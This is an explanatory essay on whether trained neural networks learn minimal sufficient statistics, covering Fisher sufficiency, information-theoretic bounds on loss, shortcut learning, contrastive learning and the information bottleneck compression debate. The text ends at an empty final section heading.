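# Do trained neural networks learn minimal sufficient statistics of their training environment?

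## Sufficiency, minimality and the claim about trained networks

In statistics, a sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps all the information in the data about some question, and a minimal sufficient statistic keeps only that information. Statisticians developed both ideas in the first half of the twentieth century to work out how much of a data set an analyst can discard without losing relevant information. Machine-learning researchers later used them to describe artificial neural networks, which turn a large input, such as a photograph or a page of text, into an internal summary and compute their answer from that summary alone. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019), which proposes a training method based on the idea, describes as common the assertion that a useful representation should be a minimal sufficient statistic. Two further questions are whether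 ordinary training produces such summaries and what they would summarize. The answers affect how far people can expect to find familiar concepts inside a network, because two learners with the same minimal summary have, in one exact sense, kept the same information.

### Summaries that lose nothing

A statistic is any function of the data, such as the average, median or largest value of a sample, or even the whole sample. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, described the object of statistical methods as "the reduction of data", by which he meant replacing more figures than the mind can take in with a few quantities that keep as much of the relevant information as possible. Information is relevant if it helps to estimate an unknown parameter θ of the population from which the sample came. Fisher's criterion of sufficiency requires a statistic to summarise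 "the whole of the relevant information supplied by the sample". Once the analyst knows its value, no other statistic from the same sample adds information about θ.

In the modern definition, a statistic T is sufficient for θ if the distribution of the data, given the value of T, does not depend on θ. The variation that remains once T is fixed has the same distribution for every θ, so it cannot help to tell one θ from another. An insufficient statistic loses information about θ. Fisher illustrated this with two ways of estimating the spread of a normal distribution, one using the average absolute deviation from the mean and the other the average squared deviation. Both approach the right answer in large samples, but the first needs 14 per cent more observations to be as accurate as the second.

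Checking the definition directly is laborious. The factorisation theorem, which Carnegie Mellon's *Lecture Notes 10* prove for discrete data, gives an easier test: T is sufficient for θ exactly when the probability of the data x splits into two factors,

p(x; θ) = h(x) · g(T(x); θ),

where h does not involve θ and g involves the data only through T. The reason is short. Among all data sets that share one value of T, the factor g is the same, so it cancels when one computes their relative probabilities. Only h remains, and h is free of θ.

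Many statistics pass this test, including the full data set. Lehmann and Scheffe (1950), in *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation*, therefore looked for the sufficient statistic that reduces the data as far as possible, and defined a sufficient statistic as minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic. The research notebook *Sufficient Statistics* calls such a statistic both necessary and sufficient, because it can be computed from any summary good enough for optimal inference.

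### Ten flips of a coin

Suppose that a coin lands heads with unknown probability θ, and that someone flips it ten times. Any sequence with k heads has probability θ^k (1 − θ)^(10 − k). The data enter this expression only through k, so the count of heads is sufficient by the factorisation theorem. It also meets the definition directly. If the count is seven, each of the 120 possible sequences has conditional probability 1/120 whether the coin is fair or heavily biased, so the order of the heads carries no further information about θ.

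A test from Carnegie Mellon's *Lecture Notes 11* shows that the count is also minimal. The test puts two data sets in the same class exactly when the ratio of their probabilities does not depend on θ. For sequences with j and k heads, the ratio is (θ / (1 − θ))^(j − k), which is constant only if j equals k. The 1,024 sequences therefore fall into eleven classes, and any coarser grouping loses information about θ.

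The full sequence is trivially sufficient, but it is not minimal, because the number of heads is also sufficient and the order of the flips cannot be recovered from it.

The first flip alone is neither sufficient nor minimal. Given that it came up heads, the chance that the other nine flips are also heads is θ^9, or about 0.002 for a fair coin and 0.39 for a coin with θ = 0.9. This chance depends on θ, so the other nine flips still hold a good deal of evidence about it. An analyst who estimates θ from the first flip alone, guessing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, will be right on average but with variance θ(1 − θ). Averaging that guess over all sequences with the same number of heads gives the fraction of heads, which has a tenth of the variance. The analyst can take this average without knowing θ because the number of heads is sufficient.

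### What minimality fixes and what it leaves open

A general way to construct a minimal sufficient statistic is to start with a prior, a probability distribution over θ that rules out no possible value, and update it on the data by Bayes' rule. The resulting posterior distribution, taken as a whole, is minimal sufficient.

The proof first shows that the posterior is a function of every sufficient statistic. For any sufficient statistic S, the factorisation theorem gives the probability of the data given θ as h(x) · g(S(x); θ). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior and divides by the total over all values of θ, so h(x) cancels and the posterior depends on the data only through S. The proof then shows that the posterior is itself sufficient. The probability of the data given θ equals the overall probability p(x), which does not involve θ, times the ratio of posterior to prior. This is a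 factorisation with the posterior as the statistic, so the posterior is sufficient. It is also minimal, because it is a function of every sufficient statistic.

The same reasoning applies to the likelihood function, which is the probability of the observed data as a function of θ, up to a constant multiple. After seven heads in ten flips, it is proportional to θ^7 (1 − θ)^3. Each of the eleven possible counts gives a different curve, so the count and the curve determine each other.

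Any two minimal statistics are functions of each other, so they differ only by an invertible relabelling. For the coin, the number of heads, the number of tails, the fraction of heads and an arbitrary code that assigns a different letter to each count are all minimal. They all produce the same partition, which groups together the possible data sets that receive the same value. Lehmann and Scheffé observed that for many purposes only the partition matters.

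Minimality therefore determines what information a summary contains, but not how the summary encodes it. The letter code holds exactly as much information about θ as the count does, but it need not place seven heads next to eight, so a straight-line formula that estimates θ from the count doesn't work on scrambled letters. A summary made of many numbers can be encoded in even more ways, because one can rotate, stretch or bend its space without losing information. A minimal summary can also be large, because outside the exponential families (a class of distributions that includes the coin and the normal curve), the smallest lossless summary generally grows with the sample.

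### The same definitions in bits

Information theory restates all this as quantities. The entropy H(X) of a variable measures its uncertainty in bits, one bit being the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z).

It is symmetric and is zero when the two are independent. Let X now stand for the data, Z for a statistic of X, and Y for the target, which Z should preserve information about. In the coin example, the target is θ, treated as a random quantity with a prior.

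The data processing inequality holds that processing cannot create information. If Z depends on X alone, perhaps with some added randomness, then I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y). Z is a sufficient statistic when the two are equal. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of self-supervised learning, points out that a copy of the input is also sufficient. A minimal sufficient statistic has the smallest I(X; Z) of all sufficient statistics. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) proves that for deterministic statistics this agrees with the older definition, in which a minimal sufficient statistic is a function of every other sufficient statistic.

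With a uniform prior on θ, the three summaries of the ten flips compare as follows.

| Summary Z | Possible values | Information about the bias, I(Z; θ) | Information about the sequence, I(X; Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 1,024 | 1.23 bits | 8.45 bits |
| Count of heads | 11 | 1.23 bits | 3.46 bits |
| First flip | 2 | 0.28 bits | 1.00 bit |

The count keeps all 1.23 bits that the sequence holds about the bias and drops about five bits about the order of the flips. The remaining 3.46 bits are more than 1.23 because the count also varies by chance from one sequence to the next, even when the bias is known.

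Measuring in bits also lets us call a summary Z approximately sufficient when the information it loses about Y, I(X; Y) − I(Z; Y), is small. For example, the number of heads in the first nine flips retains 1.17 bits about θ, so it is sufficient to within 0.06 bits.

### Representations in a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Each of its layers transforms a vector of numbers and passes the result to the next, until the last layer produces an output such as a probability for each possible answer. The vector that a layer computes from an input is the network's representation of that input at that layer, written Z. Since Z is a function of the input, it is a statistic in the sense above. Training adjusts the weights using examples to lower the loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are. A common choice is log loss, the negative logarithm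 of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer.

*Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) splits the network in two at the layer of interest. The first part computes a representation of the input, and the second, called the head, computes the answer from that representation alone. A representation is Bayes-sufficient if some head could use it to give the best possible answer to every input, leaving aside cases of zero probability. Fisher's notion of sufficiency concerns what a sample reveals about an unknown parameter, whereas Bayes-sufficiency takes the joint distribution of inputs and answers as fixed and concerns which features of an input the head needs.

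What a sufficient representation must keep depends on the loss. Suppose that one input belongs to a certain class with probability 0.55 and another with probability 0.95. If the loss counts only wrong classifications, the best answer is the same for both, and the representation may merge them. Under log loss, the network should report the probabilities themselves, so the representation has to keep the two inputs apart. Squared error requires only the average of the target given the input. A representation can also be sufficient without being minimal. If we add to a minimal representation another feature of the input that the best answer does not depend on, a head can ignore it. Performance is unchanged and the representation is still sufficient, but it is no longer minimal.

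### Four readings of "the training environment"

The claim that networks learn minimal sufficient statistics "of their training environment" is incomplete without a specified target. The literature supports at least four readings, each with a different target. In each reading, the minimal statistic is the posterior distribution over the target, by the argument given for θ, so the summaries differ too.

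One reading concerns **the label given an input**, such as the name of the animal in a photograph. A sufficient representation keeps all the information in the photograph about the name, and a minimal sufficient one amounts to the list of class probabilities. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) adopts this reading, as does most work on the information bottleneck, a trade-off between keeping little information about the input and keeping much about the label. *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance* (Räz, 2022) proves that minimal sufficient statistics are equivalent to the "homogeneous partitions" central to Wesley Salmon's account of statistical explanation in the philosophy of science.

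In Fisher's original setting, the target is the parameter of the process that generated a sample. The network reads the whole sample as one input. In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) study sequences that are each drawn from a normal distribution with its own mean and spread. To infer these parameters, a network needs the sample's average, variance and length, and can discard the individual numbers.

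A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the preceding text. Zhang and colleagues use the standard notion of predictive sufficiency, in which a statistic of the past is sufficient if it gives the same predictions as the entire past. This coincides with sufficiency for the parameter when the order of observations does not affect their probability, as with coin flips, but the two can differ in other cases. If a process moves between hidden states, the relevant summary is a probability distribution over its next state.

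The information a sufficient summary must keep also depends on how much of the future it has to predict. With a uniform prior, one head in two flips and five heads in ten both give a probability of one half for heads on the next flip. The probability that the next two flips are both heads is 0.30 in the first case and about 0.27 in the second, because ten flips give a more precise estimate of the bias. A summary sufficient for the next observation can therefore merge these two pasts, but one sufficient for the whole future has to distinguish them.

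On one reading, the representation should preserve what the input reveals about a latent variable that links parts of the world. For example, two photographs of one room resemble each other because the same furniture is in both. The arrangement of the furniture is a latent variable: no label names it, but positing it explains the resemblance. Zhang and colleagues argue for something close to this view, that a language model's representations should contain whatever latent structure makes the next word independent of the preceding ones. Work on natural latents adds a stronger condition, that the variable can be recovered from each part of the data alone.

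A representation can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a network that names the animal in a photograph may discard the layout of the background. Its representation would then be sufficient for the label but not for the scene.

### From minimal summaries to shared concepts

These definitions let us state precisely an argument that would lead from the training of a network to conclusions about the contents of human thought. The argument is a reconstruction, and no single work cited above states it in full.

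1. A network that reaches low training loss must have a representation that is at least nearly sufficient for the target.
2. Training removes information that the target does not require, so the representation ends up close to minimal.
3. Minimal sufficient statistics for the same target are unique up to an invertible relabelling.
4. People face the same prediction problem as the network, and human minds summarise it in the same way, by something close to a minimal sufficient statistic.

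Therefore, networks and people share concepts.

The first two premises are about the network, and together they imply that its representation is close to the minimal one. They have to be separate premises because, as the ignored-feature example showed, a representation can carry any amount of surplus information without increasing the loss. The third premise gives the mathematical link between learners, and the fourth applies that link to people.

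"Concept" here has to mean a way of grouping situations. Someone who has the concept of a chair, for example, treats many different views as alike in one respect. If a network and a person share a minimal statistic, they group situations identically, however activations or neurons represent the grouping. The target also has to stay the same throughout the argument. If the first premise is established for the labels of photographs, but the fourth is about the hidden causes that people infer from what they see, the two premises have different targets.

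## Why low training loss makes a representation nearly sufficient

The argument that training leads networks to shared concepts starts from the premise that a network with low loss has a nearly sufficient representation. For log loss, this premise follows from an identity with a short proof, provided that "loss" means the average over new examples from the training distribution. But near-sufficiency is weaker than it sounds, because it is also an average over that distribution, it concerns only the training target, and the raw input meets it too.

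### The three parts of the loss

Let Z be the representation at some layer, and let the head give each answer y a probability q(y | z). Let p(y | z) be the true probability of y among the inputs that the network maps to z. For each answer,

−log q(y | z) = −log p(y | z) + log [p(y | z) / q(y | z)].

Now average over the answers that occur with representation z. The first term on the right becomes the entropy of the answer given z. The second becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q), which measures how far the output probabilities lie from the true ones and is zero only when they agree. Averaging over z as well gives

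E[−log q(Y | Z)] = H(Y | Z) + E[D(p‖q)].

The network computes Z from X alone, so Z adds nothing for someone who already has X, and H(Y | X, Z) = H(Y | X). The information that X holds about Y beyond what Z holds is the conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z). Substituting for H(Y | Z),

expected log loss = H(Y | X) + I(X; Y | Z) + E[D(p‖q)].

Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropic Yet Undecodable*, attribute the first term to the ambiguity of the input, the second to the representation and the third to the readout. No network can remove the first term, H(Y | X). The second equals I(X; Y) − I(Z; Y), the information about the target that the representation has lost. Because the third term, a divergence, is never negative, the excess loss (the loss above H(Y | X)) is at least as large as the information lost. The representation is therefore exactly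 sufficient when the excess loss is zero and approximately sufficient when it is small.

A representation can be sufficient even when the loss is high, because the head may decode it badly. Santoso and colleagues give the example of a representation that stores two independent fair bits in swapped order. A head that must predict each bit from the bit's original position does no better than chance, although swapping the positions back recovers both bits.

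Applying the identity requires some knowledge of H(Y | X), but nobody knows its exact value for natural text. *Training Under Challenge* (2026) uses bounds instead. If we can prove that no predictor using X has a loss below some floor, and can find a head that reaches a certain loss using Z, then the lost information is at most the difference between that loss and the floor. Training a better head on the same representation tightens the bound.

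The expected loss must also be low, and a network that memorises its training set can have a low training loss but a high expected loss. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, uses a task in which the input is a number from 0 to 7 and 16 random bits unrelated to the label. The label is 1 for numbers of 4 or more and 0 otherwise, but random noise flips it 20 per cent of the time for even numbers and 10 per cent for odd ones. Five learning methods, including decision trees and a nearest-neighbour rule, each fitted 4,096 training labels almost perfectly, including the flipped ones. On new inputs, their error rates exceeded the lowest possible rate, 15 per cent, by 0.1 to 13.1 percentage points. A training loss near zero therefore does not guarantee a low expected loss. But when training uses each example only once, the loss just before each update estimates the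 expected loss.

### What a small average can hide

Suppose that a network's expected loss is 0.02 nats (0.029 bits) above the minimum. The representation may have lost a full bit about the target on 2.9 per cent of inputs and nothing on the rest. For example, a network that names animals could fail to distinguish two equally common species that together make up 2.9 per cent of the photographs. It could also lose five bits, enough to confuse 32 equally likely answers, on 0.6 per cent of inputs. So a network with a low average loss can still summarise rare situations very poorly. This weakens the step to shared concepts, since many human concepts apply to things that seldom occur.

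In a noisy task, 0.02 nats may be all the information the input holds about the label. Suppose the label is 1 with probability 0.6 for half of the inputs and 0.4 for the other half. The input then holds only 0.020 nats about the label, so a network that ignored its input would have an excess loss of just that amount, and its error rate would be 50 per cent instead of 40. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (2025) proves limits on the increase in expected loss from such missing information, for any loss function with a fixed maximum. For error rates, the limiting case of these bounds is an increase of at most √(I(X; Y | Z) / 2), or 10 percentage points for 0.02 nats, so the increase in the noisy task is about as large as possible. Merging the two species raises the error rate by only 1.4 points. The same excess loss can therefore occur with a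 nearly complete summary or an empty one, and telling them apart requires comparing the lost information with I(X; Y), the amount available.

### Sufficient only for the target of training

A network judged only on accuracy can merge inputs that have the same most likely label, so it needs to preserve less information than one judged on log loss. Nikolaou's task quantifies the difference.

| What the representation keeps | Information about the input | Lowest error rate | Smallest excess log loss |
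|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | 19 bits | 15% | 0 |
| Label probabilities | 2 bits | 15% | 0 |
| Most likely label | 1 bit | 15% | 0.010 nats |

All three allow the same accuracy. Keeping the second bit, which separates the noisier even numbers from the odd ones, lowers log loss by only a hundredth of a nat.

Low training loss does not ensure that a representation keeps information about anything other than the target. Santoso and colleagues trained networks to turn corrupted text into representations from which the clean text could be recovered. One training recipe rewarded agreement between the representations of a corrupted text and its clean version, and another trained the network to predict the clean text byte by byte. On 40,000 heavily corrupted test sequences, with the correct length supplied, the first recipe recovered 13.5 per cent of positions and the second 98.8 per cent. The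 recipes differed in other details too, and a low score may reflect a poor method of reading the text from the representation. But Santoso and colleagues also prove that representations can agree perfectly while containing no information about the text. If two inputs share random numbers unrelated to the text, the encoder, the part of the network that computes the representation, can output only those numbers.

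Likewise, training a model to predict the next token does not necessarily make it preserve information that matters only for tokens further ahead, so a sequence model could predict the next token well and still have incoherent internal states.

### Redundant cues and shortcuts

Suppose every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. The animal's shape and the background each determine the label. Once a representation records the background, the shape adds no information about the label, so I(X; Y | Z) is zero. The background alone is an exactly sufficient statistic, and here a minimal one.

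The shape alone is also minimal sufficient. This is consistent with the uniqueness of minimal statistics, because shape and background group the photographs identically on the training distribution, so each is a relabelling of the other. They no longer match for a cow on sand, which has probability zero in training, and a network that relies on the background will classify it as a camel.

Machine-learning researchers call such a cue a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) observes that a network's decision rule may depend entirely on a predictive feature that is only an artefact of the data set. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes the same problem in robot controllers that receive a camera image and a written instruction. If an irrelevant object always appears with a given task during training, the controller can use the object instead of the instruction.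 Tests that keep the training combinations cannot reveal this, so the paper's tests pair the object from one task with the instruction for another and measure how often the robot attempts the task that goes with the object.

Sufficiency does not determine which of several redundant cues a network will use, but training favours some cues over others. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), networks tended to rely on some cues before others, such as colour before orientation, even though all were equally valid for the task. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate how well a cue predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. They made images containing a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the class with 90 per cent reliability. A standard image network relied more on the larger shape than the best possible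 classifier would, and with a large enough difference in size it did so even when the larger shape was the less reliable cue. Redundancy cannot explain that last result, because the network lost accuracy on its own training distribution and so had not reached the lowest possible loss.

Training history also matters. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that networks handled conflicting cues better when a texture had predicted the label less reliably early in training, though later training on data rich in the shortcut could quickly undo the benefit. If training history determines which cue a network uses, two networks can both have sufficient summaries and still label an image of a cow on sand differently.

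### Every earlier layer passes too

The identity holds at any layer if the remaining layers are treated as the head. If a late layer is sufficient, the data processing inequality implies that every earlier layer and the raw input are sufficient too. Sufficiency therefore doesn't show that a layer has organised its input usefully, or whether training removes surplus information.

Shen and Dong (2025), in *A Graph Sufficiency Perspective for Neural Networks*, show that a network can easily meet the standard. They treat each neuron as a comparison between the input and an "anchor point" given by the neuron's weights, so a layer's output is a list of similarities. Their theorems cover two cases.

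The result for infinitely wide layers requires the inputs to lie in a bounded, closed region that the anchor points fill densely. The comparison must vary continuously with the anchor, and any two different inputs must give different values for at least one anchor. Under these conditions, as the number of neurons grows, the layer gives different outputs for all different inputs, and the label probabilities given Z converge to those given X. The result extends to any fixed number of layers and to the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Enough ReLU neurons together retain the information that a single one destroys.

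Random initial weights can supply the dense anchors, so this result applies before any training. It continues to apply during training if the updates never merge anchor points, which Shen and Dong consider reasonable in common regimes but difficult to guarantee in general. Such a layer keeps the whole input, so it is sufficient for every possible label regardless of the training loss.

The finite case requires stronger assumptions about the data. Suppose the inputs fall into m convex regions and the label probabilities vary by at most ε in total within each region. Shen and Dong prove that, for some choice of weights, a layer of m ReLU neurons gives different outputs for different regions. When the network maps each region to a single point, the label probabilities given the representation Z are within ε of those given the input X, and the lowest achievable classification error changes by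 at most ε. If ε = 0, the layer is exactly sufficient. For regression, where the target is a number in a range of width r, the lowest achievable mean squared error changes by at most ε²r² + εr²/2.

Such a map can also discard everything that distinguishes inputs within a region. If the regions all have different label probabilities and ε is zero, mapping each region to its own point gives the minimal sufficient statistic. The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In Shen and Dong's simulations, training succeeds in very simple cases, such as one with three classes of points in three dimensions and three neurons per layer. Shen and Dong also prove that inputs can be divided finely enough to make ε as small as desired, though there may be very many regions, and they need not be convex.

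### Approximate sufficiency without labels

Many networks learn from pairs of related items instead of labels. CLIP, for example, learns from captioned images, using one encoder for the images and another for the text. Its contrastive loss is the log loss for picking an image's own caption out of K candidates, plus the same loss for picking a caption's own image. *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Pre-training and Multimodal Generative AI* (Oko, Lin et al., 2025) applies the factorisation theorem to show that when the encoders reach the minimum of this loss, the image encoder is a sufficient statistic for predicting the caption, and the text encoder is one for predicting the image.

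For encoders that only come close, they define the sufficiency of an image encoder E as

Suff(E) = E[D(p(caption | image) ‖ p(caption | E(image)))],

the average divergence between the caption probabilities given the image and those given only its representation. This is again the information lost, I(image; caption) − I(E(image); caption), so a lower value is better. If the scores that the network gives to pairs stay within fixed limits, Suff(E) is at most the excess contrastive loss times (1 + C/K), where C depends on those limits.

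The definition is useful because it bounds the error on later tasks. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with a caption such as "a photo of a dog" for each possible label. Oko and colleagues analyse a version that averages over M captions per label. The average divergence between its output and the true label probabilities is at most the excess contrastive loss times (1 + C/K), plus a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/M. The proof assumes that the image contains no further information about the label once the caption is known. Without that assumption, an encoder could be perfectly sufficient for captions and still lack information the task needs, such as signs of a plant disease that never appears in captions.

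Lin and Mei (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, extend the theory to SimCLR, which pairs two randomly altered versions of the same image. The target for one version is the other. Their bound on a later task has the form

error ≤ c · (√Suff + ε),

where c is a constant and ε measures how much the random alterations change the correct answer. Because of the square root, cutting the lost information a hundredfold reduces its part of the bound only tenfold. The other part does not shrink with better training at all. Cropping a photograph rarely changes which animal it shows, so ε is small for naming animals. SimCLR also distorts colours, however, and for a task such as naming the colour of a car, ε can be large however low the training loss.

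## The information bottleneck and the dispute over compression

The second premise of the argument for shared concepts is that training removes information that the target does not require. The best-known case for this premise comes from the information bottleneck, a theory that treats finding a minimal sufficient statistic as a trade-off between two quantities of information. In 2017 two researchers reported that networks spend most of their training compressing their inputs. Others disputed this, and for several years researchers debated how much of the effect came from the networks and how much from the method of measurement.

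### A price for each bit

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) proposes a way to compress a signal without deciding beforehand which of its features matter. The standard theory of lossy compression requires a distortion function, which specifies how bad it is to replace one signal with another, and choosing that function in effect chooses the features. The method instead uses a second variable, Y, to define what is relevant. For a recording of speech, Y could be the transcript or the speaker's identity, and each choice calls for a different summary of the recording.

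The summary Z depends on the input X, perhaps with some randomness, and should make the following expression as small as possible:

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y).

The first term penalizes each bit the summary keeps about the input. The second rewards each bit it keeps about the target, weighted by a nonnegative number β. When β is zero, the best summary puts every input in a single class. As β rises, the best summary makes finer distinctions among inputs.

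Since I(X; Y) is fixed, the same summaries also minimise I(X; Z) + β I(X; Y | Z), where the second term is now the information lost about the target. This form shows what happens when β is large. Suppose that X has finitely many possible values and that M is a minimal sufficient statistic. M loses nothing, so its total is just I(X; M), and the best summary Z must do at least as well:

I(X; Z) + β I(X; Y | Z) ≤ I(X; M).

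Because neither term on the left can be negative, the best summary never keeps more information about the input than M does. It loses at most I(X; M)/β of information about the target, a bound that shrinks to zero as β grows. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, prove that in the limiting case, among the summaries that preserve the most information about the target, those with the smallest I(X; Z) are exactly the minimal sufficient statistics. Smaller values of β give approximate ones.

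Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the solution. The best summary assigns input x to class z with a probability proportional to

p(z) · exp(−β D(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | z))),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label probabilities for that input and those for the class. Two inputs with the same label probabilities get the same treatment at every β. When β is large, an input almost always goes to the class whose label probabilities are closest to its own.

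Nikolaou's task with the numbers from 0 to 7 shows how β sets the level of detail. We can compare four summaries of the input: the whole input (19 bits), the label probabilities (2 bits), the most likely label (1 bit) and an empty summary. Of these four, the empty summary is best for β below about 2.6, the most likely label for β between 2.6 and about 70, and the label probabilities for higher β. The label probabilities are best only at such high β because their second bit adds only 0.014 bits of information about the label. The whole input is never best because its other 17 bits add no information about the label.

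### Layers as successive summaries

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the trade-off to deep networks. A later layer can't hold more information about the input or the label than an earlier one, by the data processing inequality. They proposed plotting each layer as a point on an "information plane", with I(X; Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Z; Y) on the vertical. The bottleneck solutions for all values of β form a curve on this plane, and no representation can lie above this curve. In their view, the goal of supervised learning is to extract an approximate minimal sufficient statistic, so the layers of a good network should lie near the curve.

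The argument for compression rested on a limit that Shamir and colleagues had proved for learning from a finite sample. If a representation has K possible values and there are n training examples, an estimate from the sample of the information the representation holds about the label can exceed the true value by an amount of order K/√n, times the number of labels. Tishby and Zaslavsky took K to be roughly 2 to the power I(X; Z), so each additional bit about the input doubles the possible error. They concluded, "Compression is thus necessary for generalization", where generalization means good performance on new examples.

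The conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. An upper limit on the error shows that a heavily compressed representation will generalise if it does well on the sample. When the representation is large, the limit is too loose to show whether the network will generalise well. Tishby and Zaslavsky also made no measurements, so the path of the layers across their information plane was a hypothesis. They saw no reason to believe that existing training methods would reach the best point.

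### The experiment of 2017

Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby supplied the measurements in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, using a small synthetic task so that they could list every possible input. Each input was a pattern of 12 binary digits representing 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, so there were 4,096 patterns. The label was also binary and depended only on properties of the pattern that stay the same when the sphere rotates. Rotations sort the patterns into 64 groups, and for rules of this kind the groups form a minimal sufficient partition. The labels were slightly random, so the input carried about 0.99 bits of information about them. Some later papers wrongly give the task as MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used only for a separate check on the training updates.

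The networks had up to seven hidden layers, the layers between input and output, with 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Each hidden neuron applied tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Training used stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using one small random batch of examples at a time, and the loss did not penalise complicated representations. To estimate the mutual information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins, replaced each neuron's output with its bin, and counted how often each combination of bins occurred across the 4,096 patterns. They did this for 50 networks with different initial weights and training samples.

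When Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained their networks on 85 per cent of the patterns, two phases appeared. In the fitting phase, which took a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. In the compression phase, which took thousands, I(X; Z) fell while the information about the label mostly continued to rise. The layers ended close to the bottleneck curve. Even in this original experiment, compression helped only when there were enough data. With only 5 per cent of the patterns, the second phase also removed much of the information about the label, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the resulting overfitting largely to compression.

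Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby explained the second phase by the randomness of the training method. Early in training, different batches mostly changed the weights in similar ways. After about 350 epochs, the average change became small compared with the differences between batches, and the weights began to drift almost at random among settings with low training error. They argued that such a random walk ends in the most disordered distribution of weights that the training error allows, and that this maximises H(X | Z), the uncertainty about the input that remains once the representation is known. Since H(X) is fixed, maximising H(X | Z) minimises I(X; Z).

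They believed that this process was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning. They also concluded that deep networks in effect find approximate minimal sufficient statistics, which is the second premise almost word for word. They found similar phases on a second synthetic rule. On MNIST, they found the same change in the training updates but did not measure mutual information.

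### Saturating neurons

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues challenged the two phases, the role of randomness and the link to generalisation. They reproduced the original result with the original code and then replaced tanh with ReLU. Since ReLU has no upper limit, they spread 100 bins over the range of activations that occurred during training. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Larger networks trained on MNIST showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU under a different estimation method. Two other functions showed a similar contrast on the original task. Softsign, which levels off at both ends more gently than tanh, showed modest compression, and softplus, a smoothed ReLU, showed none.

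Saxe and colleagues traced the difference to saturation. A tanh neuron with small weights operates on the nearly straight middle part of the curve. As its weights grow during training, most of its outputs move towards −1 or 1 and fall into the outermost bins.

A neuron with one input is enough to reproduce the effect. Suppose the input x is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability, which gives it two bits of entropy. The neuron computes tanh(w·x), and training raises the weight w from 0.1 to 2. The outputs for −1 and −3 are the negatives of those for 1 and 3.

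| Weight w | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = 3 | Information with bins of width 0.5 | Information with bins of width 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.291 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.905 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.99999 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The true mutual information is two bits throughout, because the function is invertible at every weight and x can be computed exactly from the output and w. The measured information depends on the bin width. With wide bins, it rises and then falls, as in the two phases. Narrow bins delay the fall but don't prevent it. At w = 4, the outputs for x = 1 and x = 3 both exceed 0.99 and land in the same bin of width 0.01. Bins of width 1 separate the outputs only by sign, so the measured information is one bit at every stage.

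Saxe and colleagues found the same sensitivity in the full tanh network that had shown compression. They spaced the bins evenly along each neuron's total input, before the tanh function, instead of along its output. These bins cover much narrower ranges of output near −1 and 1, and the compression disappeared from most layers. With bins as fine as the computer's numerical precision, most layers kept all 12 bits of information about the input throughout training. Only the smallest layers near the output lost any, close to the end.

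### Randomness and generalisation

Saxe and colleagues tested whether compression depends on the random walk that weights follow under stochastic gradient descent. They used full-batch gradient descent, which removes the random walk by computing each update from the whole training set. Tanh networks compressed about as much as they did under stochastic gradient descent. ReLU and linear networks did not compress, even though their training updates underwent the change that was supposed to start compression.

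They also found a gap in the theoretical argument. A random walk may lead to a highly disordered distribution of weights across many training runs, but H(X | Z) measures uncertainty about the input within one trained network. There is no general reason why weights typical of that distribution should make H(X | Z) large.

In these experiments, networks generalised well or badly whether or not they compressed. The original tanh networks compressed and the ReLU networks did not, but both generalised well. When Saxe and colleagues trained tanh networks on only 30 per cent of the patterns, the networks compressed but overfitted. They also tested linear networks, whose neurons apply no nonlinear function. The mutual information in these networks can be calculated exactly if one assumes a fixed amount of noise in the hidden layer. None of the linear networks compressed, but some generalised well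 and others overfitted badly.

One of their experiments gives the second premise some support. They trained a linear network on 30 inputs that affected the answer and 70 that did not. Total information about the input, I(X; Z), showed no compression phase. But information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell while the network was still learning to use the other 30. Ignoring the irrelevant inputs improves the predictions, so training on the loss is enough to suppress them, at least partly. This is the kind of compression the premise requires, but it happened during fitting.

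### The reply and later measurements

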